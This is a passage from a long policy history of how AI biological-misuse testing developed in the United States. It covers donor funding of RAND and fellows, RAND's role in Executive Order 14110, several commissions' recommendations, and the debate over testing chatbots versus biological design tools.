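Critics and defenders of the grants have mostly argued about whether the money biased the results. RAND's planning exercise is good evidence that it didn't, because it found no significant advantage for teams with a language model, and a donor trying to spread alarm would have wanted the opposite result. The origin of biological misuse testing, however, depends on why anyone asked the question, and Matheny conceded that sponsors usually decide which questions are asked. Unlike contract money, a gift is his to spend as he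 likes, but a donor can get much the same effect by choosing a recipient who already wants to ask the question.

The gifts mattered more to RAND's new centers than to RAND as a whole. RAND's income in 2023 was more than $350 million, so that year's $15.5 million in gifts were about 4 percent of it. Nevo's center had only a handful of researchers at the end of 2023. Without donors, it would probably have been much smaller, or might not have existed.

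### Politico's first investigation

Politico focused mainly on AI fellows in Washington. The Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen of them. Three senators working on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow who dealt with AI or biosecurity. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, all of which have responsibilities for countering biological weapons.

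The critics Politico interviewed thought this network was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, mentioned bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She also feared that government licensing of advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction."

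People connected to Open Philanthropy also had personal and financial ties to the companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and recommended one of the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Those named rejected the idea that any of this amounted to control:

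- Mike Levine, for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the people it funded did not share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most.
- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program had no policy goals and did not select applicants for their views on long-term risk.
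- Jeffrey Hiday, for RAND, said strict rules prevented donors from influencing its analysis.
- CSET said that it chose its own research projects and recommendations, although Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.

Politico found an August 2022 document that qualifies Zwetsloot's answer. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although the document also welcomed different ideologies. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but Politico got much of its information about the fellows from Horizon's own website. Several ethics experts made the narrower argument that Congress should not let fellows work on policy in which their funders had an interest, or should at least disclose the connection fully.

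The article is less about biology, and its most relevant episode is Alstott's testimony to a Senate panel in September 2023 on catastrophic AI risks, particularly biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had deepened his own fears. Politico also obtained an email of April 19, 2023, in which Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND had received its first $5.5 million that month. Alstott marked the plan as not being a RAND report and asked people to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because he hadn't finished it.

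A man who had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies didn't need a grant to hold these opinions, although the timing is suggestive. The grant more plausibly gave him staff and time to promote them. Politico gave no evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked RAND or anyone else to test a chatbot for biological misuse.

### RAND's part in the executive order

In a second investigation that December, Politico examined RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about it. According to the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Matheny acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House with it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that Alstott and others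 at RAND had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4.

Section 4 of the order contains its tasks on AI and biological weapons. If Politico was right, the tasks that brought several federal departments into testing AI models for biological misuse came partly from researchers at a think tank that received AI safety funding. Those tasks would then be weaker evidence that biodefense officials themselves wanted the testing.

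Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor RAND's Meselson Center had taken a direct part in the order or known about it beforehand, though their work might have influenced some of it indirectly. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing it. Neither statement rules out that Alstott and his colleagues supplied drafts. RAND's help therefore seems to have come from its technology policy researchers, not its biosecurity center, although the best-known of those researchers had once managed biosecurity projects for IARPA.

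Cruz also wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony of the previous month. This is weaker evidence of authorship than it appears, because the White House could have taken the same policies from other sources. For nearly two decades, biosecurity experts had wanted sellers to screen DNA orders, and the AI companies had promised in July 2023 to red-team their models for biological risks. Nevo's general defense was that RAND had always given policymakers research and analysis. That is true, but RAND could still have had a great deal of influence on this order.

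In his letter, Cruz treated the order as a plan to control what Americans could say and see online, and he connected it with RAND's earlier research on disinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. He barely mentioned biological weapons. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, though Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies. Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, all for AI, whereas Politico counted $15.5 million and said most of it was for biosecurity. They may have counted different grants.

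Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarizes Senator Cruz's five requests to RAND, which he wanted answered by September 27, 2024. They included a full account of RAND's part in the order, the names of staff who had worked with the government, and a list of meetings. Drafts, emails and meeting dates would have shown whether the biological provisions began at RAND, in the White House or in a department, but RAND is not known to have replied publicly.

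### The documents reported in 2026

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported on records the Examiner had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While at the White House, Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy, using a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding, and the article presented the arrangement as a possible conflict of interest.

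Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and had wanted throughout his career for the United States to lead the world in safe and trustworthy AI. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records also show, in his favor, that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it kept paying him, so taxpayers, not the donor, ultimately paid for his White House work.

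The policy the newspaper linked to him most closely was the restriction on exports of advanced computer chips to China, which is unrelated to biological testing. But few people were involved, according to the records. Buchanan, whom RAND's president had hired, later became the White House's special adviser on AI, so he was one of the officials responsible for AI policy when RAND's researchers offered advice on the executive order. The *Examiner* cautioned that such ties don't mean a donor dictates anyone's opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

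### Which came first, the money or the worry?

The simplest reading of this history is that AI safety money created the biosecurity community's interest in AI. The best evidence for this is the difference between groups that had the money and groups that did not. RAND and Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, both with Open Philanthropy grants, had tested language models by the end of 2023. IARPA designed its program for testing language models that year but left out biology, and the Homeland Security office responsible for biological weapons was still planning in mid-2024 to add AI to its regular threat assessments.

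But the groups with money differed from the others in more than funding. Esvelt needed only a classroom and an hour to test a chatbot, while a government office has to find a budget, hold a competition and consult its lawyers. The account of his class, published in June 2023, lists no funder. That interpretation also doesn't fit the earliest work, which came out of European arms control and was sponsored by the German and Swiss governments.

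The other reading is that both interests grew from an older concern with global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilization. A donor or researcher who starts by asking what could kill billions of people is likely to arrive at both engineered pandemics and advanced AI, so funding for the two would overlap even if neither interest led to the other.

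There is good evidence that such a concern existed before the funding. The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, included both Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on AI risk and a chapter on biotechnology by the biosecurity specialists Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba. Open Philanthropy made biosecurity and AI priorities in about 2015, within a single program on catastrophic risks. Matheny had written about human extinction in 2007, and when he took over at RAND he said he hoped people would remember him for reducing the probability of extinction by at least a tiny fraction of a percent.

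Matheny and Alstott had both worked on biosecurity for the government before Open Philanthropy gave anything to CSET or RAND, so the older concern explains their involvement better than the money does. The money better explains the size and timing of what they built, such as RAND's two centers and a fellowship program that put staff in Senate offices within a year or so. It probably let many more people work full-time on an interest that a few already had.

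Matheny is hard to place in a counterfactual world without AI safety researchers. That world has to exclude people whose stated purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, but his was to reduce catastrophic risks of every kind. Including him would keep many of the connections that brought AI and biosecurity together, while excluding him would also remove some of the biosecurity work of the 2000s and 2010s, so the counterfactual would no longer show what the biosecurity community would have done by itself.

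Grant applications and related correspondence would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether the money or the concern about AI came first. They should show whether Open Philanthropy suggested AI to biosecurity groups that had not mentioned it, or whether the groups raised it themselves, ideally in documents from before their first grant. IARPA's internal records from Matheny's and Alstott's time there would also help, because the government funded the agency and no AI safety donor had a say in its work. For example, a 2016 memo about how machine learning might help a weapon maker would be strong evidence that the concern came first.

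A researcher could also compare similar biosecurity centers with and without the grants, and check whether the funded centers turned to AI only after the money arrived. The comparison would have to account for donors choosing centers that were already interested in AI. A sudden loss of funding would avoid that problem. One occurred in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ended its founder's large donations to both fields. Groups that had been working on AI only for the money should then have stopped. But the result would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which gave every biosecurity group a new reason to take AI seriously regardless of funding.

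## 2018–2026: Commissions that brought AI and biology to Congress

Congress had sources of advice about AI and biology besides donor-funded fellows and think tanks. It created a commission on AI in 2018 and another on biotechnology in 2022, and a private commission of former officials had been pressing it to improve biodefense since 2015. None of the three is known to have asked for biological misuse testing before the AI companies began it. Such a request would have been good evidence that national-security advisers would have started the practice unprompted. The AI commission warned about engineered pathogens in March 2021, more than a year before OpenAI recruited testers for GPT-4, but the tests it asked for were for other problems. The biotechnology commission considered biological testing of AI models in 2024, and the private commission made it a priority in 2026.

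### The AI commission's warning about pathogens

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense law it passed in 2018, and funded it with defense money. It was to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included Oracle's chief executive, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Jason Matheny, who then ran CSET.

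The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that the United States was not prepared "to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted to defend against malign uses of AI, but wrote much more about winning the competition with China, for which they proposed $40 billion in federal funding for AI research.

*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's report, lists biology as the last of five threats, after disinformation, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems. The commission warned that AI might let someone engineer a pathogen to be especially lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. SIPRI researchers had considered a similar targeted weapon two years earlier and cautioned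 against exaggerating the danger.

The commission wanted the National Biodefense Strategy to cover human enhancement, the malicious use of genetic data, and how rival countries might exploit biotechnology. It also wanted officials to warn people about foreign access to their genetic information, particularly about links between the Chinese government and BGI, a large Chinese genomics company that had sold Covid-19 tests around the world. These recommendations had little to do with terrorists or AI models.

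The same chapter recommended red teams that would act as attackers, trying to break government AI systems and make them violate the rules for appropriate behavior. Because few people had the skills, the commission suggested that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies share the teams. It was concerned that an enemy could corrupt an AI system's data or fool the system into making mistakes.

In a later chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described testing as a way for agencies to know that their systems would "perform as intended". It recommended that the Pentagon build a testing program and that NIST supply and regularly update the standards and measurements. Such tests check for failures, so a chatbot that gave a terrorist accurate answers could pass.

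The commission warned about AI and engineered pathogens in the same chapter where it proposed red-teaming AI, but it did not connect the two. The state of the technology is enough to explain this. In early 2021, the AI systems the government was buying mostly recognized images or sorted data, and language models were unreliable on science. A commission reporting two years later would have seen GPT-4 and might well have asked for tests of AI models for biological misuse.

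The commission's concern about biology looks largely independent of AI safety. Congress funded it, and most of its members came from technology companies, the military and intelligence. In the published summary of the threats chapter, the only outside source for the passage on biotechnology is a Reuters report about BGI. But Matheny, a member whose think tank depended on Open Philanthropy, may have been responsible for that passage. He knew more about biological weapons than most of the other members, and the commission did not say who had proposed the passage.

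### The biotechnology commission considers testing

The defense law for fiscal year 2022 created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study how biotechnology would affect national defense. It is also federally funded. Its 12 members are scientists, executives, former officials and four serving members of Congress, including its chairman, Senator Todd Young.

In January 2024, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published four short papers on "AIxBio", the combination of AI and biology. The first, *Introduction to AI and Biotech*, lists three main risks: the United States might fail to use AI in biotechnology and fall behind its rivals, inaccurate models might waste researchers' time, and AI might help someone make and spread a harmful biological agent. The staff noted that there was very little quantitative evidence about the last risk.

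*Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a paper by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, concluded that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet and could not provide hands-on laboratory training. The risk it listed for amateurs was that a chatbot might convince them they knew everything they needed to know. The commission was more worried about experts with biological design tools.

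The staff based their view of language models partly on RAND's planning exercise, published that same month. That exercise was too small to support so firm a conclusion. The staff also cited work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and CSET. Open Philanthropy, AI safety's main donor, had funded all three organizations, so even a congressional commission with its own budget learned about the subject largely from the donor's grantees. The staff ended up fairly unworried, so the donor evidently did not dictate their answer.

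The staff did want better evidence, and suggested that the government or industry establish "safe and systematic ways" to assess the risk from both kinds of model. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024) says Congress could authorize NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to set up an independent group to assess models for biological risks. The group would include experts in both biology and computing, adapt its methods to each type of model, and work quickly enough not to hold up innovation.

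This is the earliest known proposal from any of the three commissions to test AI models for biological misuse. It came 17 months after OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 and three months after President Biden's executive order assigned related work to NIST. The staff described all the options as ideas the commission was still considering.

Seven of the commission's 11 options were meant to promote innovation, for example through shared biological data, more computing power and a network of cloud labs. Two concerned oversight of models, one through the independent group and the other through guidance on publishing computer code that could be used for harm. The last two were a regular intelligence assessment of future threats and a comparison of American biotechnology with that of rival countries.

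### Concern about China and concern about misuse

The staff also wanted the proposed comparison with rival countries to help the government "calibrate" its oversight of AI and biology so that the United States would not give up a competitive advantage. Safety rules would then depend partly on how fast China was advancing.

Four biosecurity organizations objected to making competition the main basis for oversight: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology program and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) welcomed most of the staff's ideas on the organizations' behalf, but argued that the principal aim should be to protect the public from the worst consequences, above all pandemics.

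Fear of falling behind China and fear of misuse can start from the same statement about AI and engineered pathogens but lead to different policies. People with the first fear want more data, faster computers and lighter regulation, while people with the second want to know what a model can do before the public gets it, even if finding out takes time. The two concerns are partly compatible, because a government that fears Chinese biological weapons has reason to learn what AI can contribute to one. But the AI commission had that fear in 2021 and responded with warnings about genetic data.

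The four organizations asked for much more testing than the commission's staff had proposed:

- Developers of models with significant dual-use risks would have to evaluate and red-team them, looking at a minimum for abilities that could lead to a pandemic.
- A federal agency would audit the models, which meant both checking the developers' work and running tests of its own.
- The agency would tell Congress what new powers it needed to act on a dangerous result.

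Hopkins and colleagues thought the last point important because it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to audit a model or act on one it found dangerous. They also reported that too few people seemed able to red-team leading models for biological threats, and suggested more money for NIST and specialized courses at universities.

Hopkins and colleagues took some of their reasoning from older disputes over dangerous research. The commission's staff had suggested guidance on what computer code to publish. Hopkins and colleagues replied that by the time of publication, collaborators have already shared the dangerous information, often without any security. Scientific journals had also told the government that they didn't want to make such decisions. Review should therefore take place before a project begins, as biosecurity specialists had long recommended for experiments on dangerous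 pathogens. AI safety researchers had reached a similar conclusion about testing models before release, but the dispute over the 2011 bird flu papers could have led to it independently.

The response is strong evidence that established biosecurity organizations wanted testing by April 2024, and weaker evidence that they would have wanted it independently. Open Philanthropy had funded at least two of the four organizations. Johns Hopkins had also brought leading AI companies, government officials and biosecurity experts together in November 2023, and that meeting convinced its staff that companies and government needed a forum for sharing red-teaming results. By then the companies had been testing for more than a year and had results to share. The organizations' request for mandatory tests repeated a proposal Tom Inglesby had made to a Senate subcommittee, also in November 2023, about a week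 after Biden signed his order. Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins center and helped write the response.

### The April 2025 report

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* on April 8, 2025. According to Mondaq's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's Final Report Includes Recommendations*, the members had consulted stakeholders more than 1,800 times and wanted the United States to advance faster than China in biotechnology and slow China's progress. They called for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years, and their first recommendation was a national office to coordinate biotechnology policy.

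The commission cited AI as a prominent reason to act quickly. According to MeriTalk, it thought AI was starting to decipher the patterns that govern living things and that biotechnology was advancing faster than it had two years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* describes a warning that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and was quickly becoming dominant.

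The commission also addressed misuse. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, quotes the commission's view that the country must detect and characterize biological threats early to protect itself against "adversaries' misuse of biotechnology". Detection helps after someone has made or released a pathogen, whereas testing an AI model might help earlier. The commission's main recommendations did not include mandatory testing of models before release, which the four organizations had asked for a year before.

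Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission and served on the biotechnology commission, also had ties to AI safety. He was among Anthropic's first investors in 2021. In March 2025, a month before the biotechnology commission reported, he published a paper with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warning that AI could help malicious people make lethal pathogens. So Schmidt was worried about misuse by the time the biotechnology commission finished. His influence on the AI commission's report is a separate matter, because he had chaired that commission for two years before Anthropic existed.

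Young also had a connection, through the Horizon fellow who worked in his office in 2023. But a fellow in a senator's office is far from controlling a 12-member commission, and the result would presumably have disappointed a fellow who wanted to steer it toward AI safety.

### The private biodefense commission

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which has no mandate from Congress, began in 2014 as a private panel led by Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. Its members have included Donna Shalala, a former health secretary, and Tom Daschle, whose Senate office received one of the anthrax letters of 2001. The Atlantic Council's *About the Commission* describes it as the only such body of former high-level policymakers from both parties.

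The commission depends on donors, which by 2018 included Open Philanthropy. It is therefore less independent of AI safety money than the two commissions that Congress paid for, although its members come almost entirely from traditional politics and biodefense.

In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, a plan to develop the technology needed to prevent pandemics. Its 15 priorities included vaccines, widespread genetic sequencing and outbreak forecasting. AI was not one of them, although machine learning would have been useful for several. In April 2024 the commission published *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, which made 36 recommendations and had no separate chapter on AI.

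The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI its sixteenth priority in July 2026, a month after holding a public meeting called "Pandora's Prompt". Its report, *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), counts the ability to evaluate models as a biodefense technology that the United States has badly neglected. The commission asked for standard benchmarks, repeated uplift studies with meaningful comparison groups, structured red teaming, and secure facilities for the most sensitive tests. It wanted the government to be able to test leading chatbots, models that anyone can download, and specialized biological models before release. It also described an exchange that both sides needed, in which the government would share information about biological threats with companies in return for access to their best models.

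This is nearly everything an advocate of biological misuse testing could want, but it came almost four years after the first tests. The commission's sources also suggest that its concern did not arise independently. Of the ten works in its endnotes, three are OpenAI publications and a fourth is an open letter whose first signatory is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Another is the 2020 paper by John O'Brien, who has worked for the commission, and Cassidy Nelson, who did her biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

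The first endnote cites a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers on whether AI-designed proteins could get past the screening of DNA orders. Its senior author, Horvitz, had served on the AI commission. Gerald Parker, the former Homeland Security official who had described the limits of the department's threat testing in the 2000s, advised the private commission as an ex officio member. He also ran the biosecurity program at the Scowcroft Institute, one of the four organizations that asked for mandatory testing in 2024. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups with no people in common.

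The commission's most alarming claim was that controlled trials had shown people with modest scientific training producing significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. The claim concerns plans, which are easier to produce than pathogens. It also has no endnote, so readers can't identify the trials or check how large the improvement was or how many people took part.

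### From recommendations to law

Congress considered the subject before any of the commissions proposed biological testing. In July 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced a bill that would have required the health department to assess whether AI, including models anyone can download, could help someone develop dangerous pathogens. It did not become law.

The table follows the main recommendations from the three commissions and the four biosecurity organizations.

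| Recommendation | From | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing whether government AI is reliable | AI commission, 2021 | Congress had already told NIST to write a voluntary framework for AI risks, which appeared in 2023 |
| Warnings about BGI and foreign access to genetic data | AI commission, 2021 | A law of December 2025 restricts federal dealings with biotechnology companies of concern |
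| An independent group, overseen by NIST, to assess models for biological risk | Biotechnology commission staff, 2024 | No law; NIST's AI Safety Institute tested some models by agreement with companies |
| A Pentagon partnership to try out AI in biotechnology | Biotechnology commission staff, 2024 | The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2025 included a similar pilot program |
| Mandatory evaluations and red teaming for severe biological risks | Four biosecurity organizations, 2024 | No federal requirement by July 2026 |
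| A national office to coordinate biotechnology policy | Biotechnology commission, 2025 | Members of the commission introduced a bill the same week |
| Facilities for testing AI models before release | Bipartisan Commission, 2026 | No bill known by early October 2026 |

A law that follows a commission's recommendation may have had other causes. Many members of Congress, for example, were already suspicious of Chinese biotechnology companies and would probably have restricted them without the AI commission's warning. The bill for a coordination office is more clearly linked to a recommendation, because the bill's sponsors had helped write that recommendation.

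In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense acknowledged that no federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. This private commission had recommended a national biodefense strategy in 2015, and Congress required one by law the following year. Four members of Congress sat on the biotechnology commission. Both commissions could get proposals into legislation when they made them a priority, but neither had done that for testing AI models by the time the companies and the White House took it up.

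## 2023–2026: Whether to test chatbots or biological design tools first

Every organization that tested AI models for biological misuse had to decide whether to start with chatbots or biological design tools. A chatbot explains biology to anyone who asks, while a biological design tool proposes new molecules or genomes, usually to a specialist. The choice offers some evidence of what the AI safety and biosecurity communities would each have done alone. AI safety researchers mostly study general-purpose models, so one would expect them to start with chatbots. Many biosecurity specialists had spent two decades on synthetic biology and risky experiments, which are closer to design tools, so one would expect them to start there. The two communities' publications since 2023 partly fit this expectation, although several biosecurity groups began with chatbots and some AI safety groups worked on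 design tools.

### Wider access or worse harm

Jonas Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tools" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which he first circulated in June 2023. He argued that language models would mainly let more people attempt attacks that only a few experts can carry out now, without making the worst possible attack any worse. The models can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it to a beginner, point out problems the user had not thought of and suggest why an experiment failed.

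Sandbrink thought design tools could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the most harm that anyone could cause. Some biologists think evolution keeps natural pathogens from being both extremely contagious and extremely deadly, and he thought a future design tool might help a skilled group get around that limit. More predictable weapons might also tempt governments, which have often found biological weapons too unreliable to use.

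Sandbrink was worried about the combination of chatbots and design tools, and a rough calculation helps explain why. Suppose a chatbot made ten times as many people capable of an attack, and a design tool made the worst attack ten times as deadly. If people's willingness to attack stayed the same, each change alone would multiply the expected deaths by ten. Together they would multiply them by a hundred, but only if the newly capable people could also use the design tool. He therefore wanted researchers to track how much chatbots were making design tools easier to use.

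He called most of these risks speculative and did not treat the distinction as permanent. Design tools might eventually help less skilled people too, if their designs worked without much laboratory testing, and language models retrained on biological data might become the best design tools.

His recommendations fit the expected pattern less well than his analysis does. He wanted independent experts to test general-purpose models before release, and cited OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as a prototype. For design tools, he suggested discussing whether developers should verify their users' identities. He also wanted governments to require screening of DNA orders, which would help against both kinds of model. He was a biosecurity researcher and had given design tools their name, but he proposed testing mainly for chatbots. Open Philanthropy was funding his doctorate, so it is harder to tell whether he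 would have reached the same view without contact with AI safety.

### Why the two need different tests

A chatbot answers in ordinary language, so experts can write questions for it and grade the replies, and researchers can compare beginners with and without it. Most design tools produce a sequence or a structure and can't answer questions about weapons. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues say in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that testers would have to give such models computational tasks instead. ProteinGym, an existing set of tasks, compares a model's predictions of how changes affect a protein with laboratory measurements.

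A high score on those tasks shows that a model has learned something about proteins, but not that its new designs would work. Specialists told the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2023 that they considered a protein design tool successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs met their intended criteria. To find out which designs work, someone has to make them in a laboratory. If a design is for something dangerous, testing it creates that danger and might also revive the legal argument over Project Bacchus.

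Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one. Los Alamos used the same idea in its experiment with novices. A proxy can mislead because a model might do well on the harmless task and badly on the dangerous one, or the reverse.

The comparison group would also have to change, because most design tools still require scientific training and a study of complete beginners would mainly measure whether they could run the software. A better study would compare specialists using the new tool with equally skilled specialists using older methods. It would need protein engineers, people who can run the models, and a secure laboratory. A national laboratory may have all of these on one site, while Anthropic had to hire a consultancy even to write questions for Claude. Design tools therefore suited biodefense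 institutions better than chatbots did.

### What each group put first

NTI's main report on the subject, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, October 2023), drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and covered both chatbots and biological design tools. Nearly all of the experts thought that someone could use a chatbot to look for harmful information, but they disagreed about how much it would help. Some thought that design tools were more likely than chatbots to produce something more harmful than anything found in nature. Many said a more immediate problem was that protein design tools could produce sequences that DNA sellers' screening software would not recognize.

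Carter and colleagues recommended testing AI models of all kinds before release, with teams that included specialists in AI, biosecurity and microbiology. They noted that chatbot developers already had some safeguards, but that design tools still lacked built-in ones.

Carter and colleagues interviewed people from both communities, including Rocco Casagrande, Kevin Esvelt, Sandbrink, RAND's Jason Matheny and Sella Nevo, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also interviewed protein engineers and microbiologists with no obvious tie to AI safety. They thanked Fidelity Charitable for its support, but that organization passes on other people's donations, so the acknowledgment doesn't show who gave the money.

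The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went further in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the 2025 article. Pannu and colleagues argued that nobody could test a model for every possible biological crime or accident, so testers should begin with abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, animals or plants. They thought the question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" was too vague and hard to apply to anything other than a chatbot. They also wanted tests to cover accidents, since a well-meaning scientist could create something dangerous by mistake with a design tool.

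They based their list of worrying abilities on seven categories from American biosecurity policy on dual-use research, working out what an AI model might contribute to each. Those categories closely resemble the seven in the Fink report of 2004. In the 2025 version, they wrote that only one of their examples had been fully achieved and confirmed scientifically. They also advised against building tests around lists of particular pathogens, because such lists miss new threats and can make officials complacent.

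Biosecurity specialists could have reasoned this way even if AI safety had never existed. But applying this reasoning to AI models before release was no longer a new idea in 2024, and Pannu and colleagues discussed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples to build on. Open Philanthropy had also funded their center for years.

The National Academies took the narrowest view of the subject in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study published in March 2025. The Defense Department requested the study, according to the National Academies, and paid for it together with the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences. The committee's assignment did not mention chatbots and was to consider biological design tools and the data that train them, particularly in relation to threats that could spread as an epidemic or pandemic.

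Executive Order 14110 required the Pentagon to commission the study, so the study is better evidence of what the White House wanted in October 2023 than of whether defense officials would have chosen design tools on their own.

The committee found that current tools could help design toxins and other relatively simple molecules, but that no available tool could design a wholly new virus. The main obstacle was a lack of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and nobody has a comparable dataset linking viruses' genes to how they spread or cause disease. The committee wanted the government to watch for particular developments, such as the creation of such a dataset, and respond if they occurred. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about the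 study, praises the committee for avoiding blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

Part of that assessment soon needed updating. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in California, reported using AI models to design complete virus genomes, of which 16 out of roughly 300 worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, have very small genomes and were modeled on a natural virus, so they are much simpler than anything that could cause a human pandemic.

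Pannu and colleagues listed what 12 leading AI developers had published about biological testing by March 15, 2024. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had described a test or said they had done one, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had explained their methods in detail. The published studies were all about language models, and Pannu and colleagues knew of no independent assessment of a biological model.

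Even the six were hard to compare. Google DeepMind said it had put 50 hostile questions about biology to its Gemini model, but a later version of the paper omitted the passage. Anthropic had said it would consult experts if non-experts answered dangerous questions more than 25 percent more accurately with its model than with Google search alone. Microsoft said it had thresholds but didn't publish them.

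The table compares the three biosecurity documents with the companies.

| | Language models | Biological design tools | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, 2023 | Covered | Covered | Test all kinds of model before release, and develop safeguards for design tools |
| Pannu and colleagues, 2024 | Covered | Covered | Abilities that could lead to a pandemic, in either kind of model |
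| National Academies, 2025 | Not in the assignment | Covered | Watch for new data and abilities |
| 12 AI developers, March 2024 | Six reported tests | None reported tests | Whether a chatbot helps with a weapon |

All three biosecurity documents therefore cover design tools and two cover chatbots, while half of the 12 companies had reported testing chatbots and none a design tool. The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because companies test what they sell and most of these sold general-purpose models. Pannu and colleagues also left academic developers out of their list because none had published a way of testing a biological model. Recommending a test also takes much less work than running one, so the biosecurity organizations could more easily cover both kinds of model.

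### Most design tools were free to download

Access to design tools was rarely an obstacle. In their report's list of examples, Carter and colleagues marked 15 of 19 design tools as open source, compared with two of eight general-purpose language models.

From at least 2023, a biodefense laboratory could have downloaded a leading design tool and tested it without permission from anyone. Such laboratories had the necessary biologists, and their field was already discussing the danger. Yet Pannu and colleagues knew of no published independent assessment when their article appeared in 2025. This counts against the view that biodefense institutions would have tested AI models promptly if the companies had given them access.

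Secrecy could explain some of the lack of published results, particularly since a successful test of a design tool may produce a dangerous design. A laboratory might also have judged that the tools were not yet good enough to be worth testing. Testing a design tool also has less effect on its release, because academic developers usually publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw them afterward.

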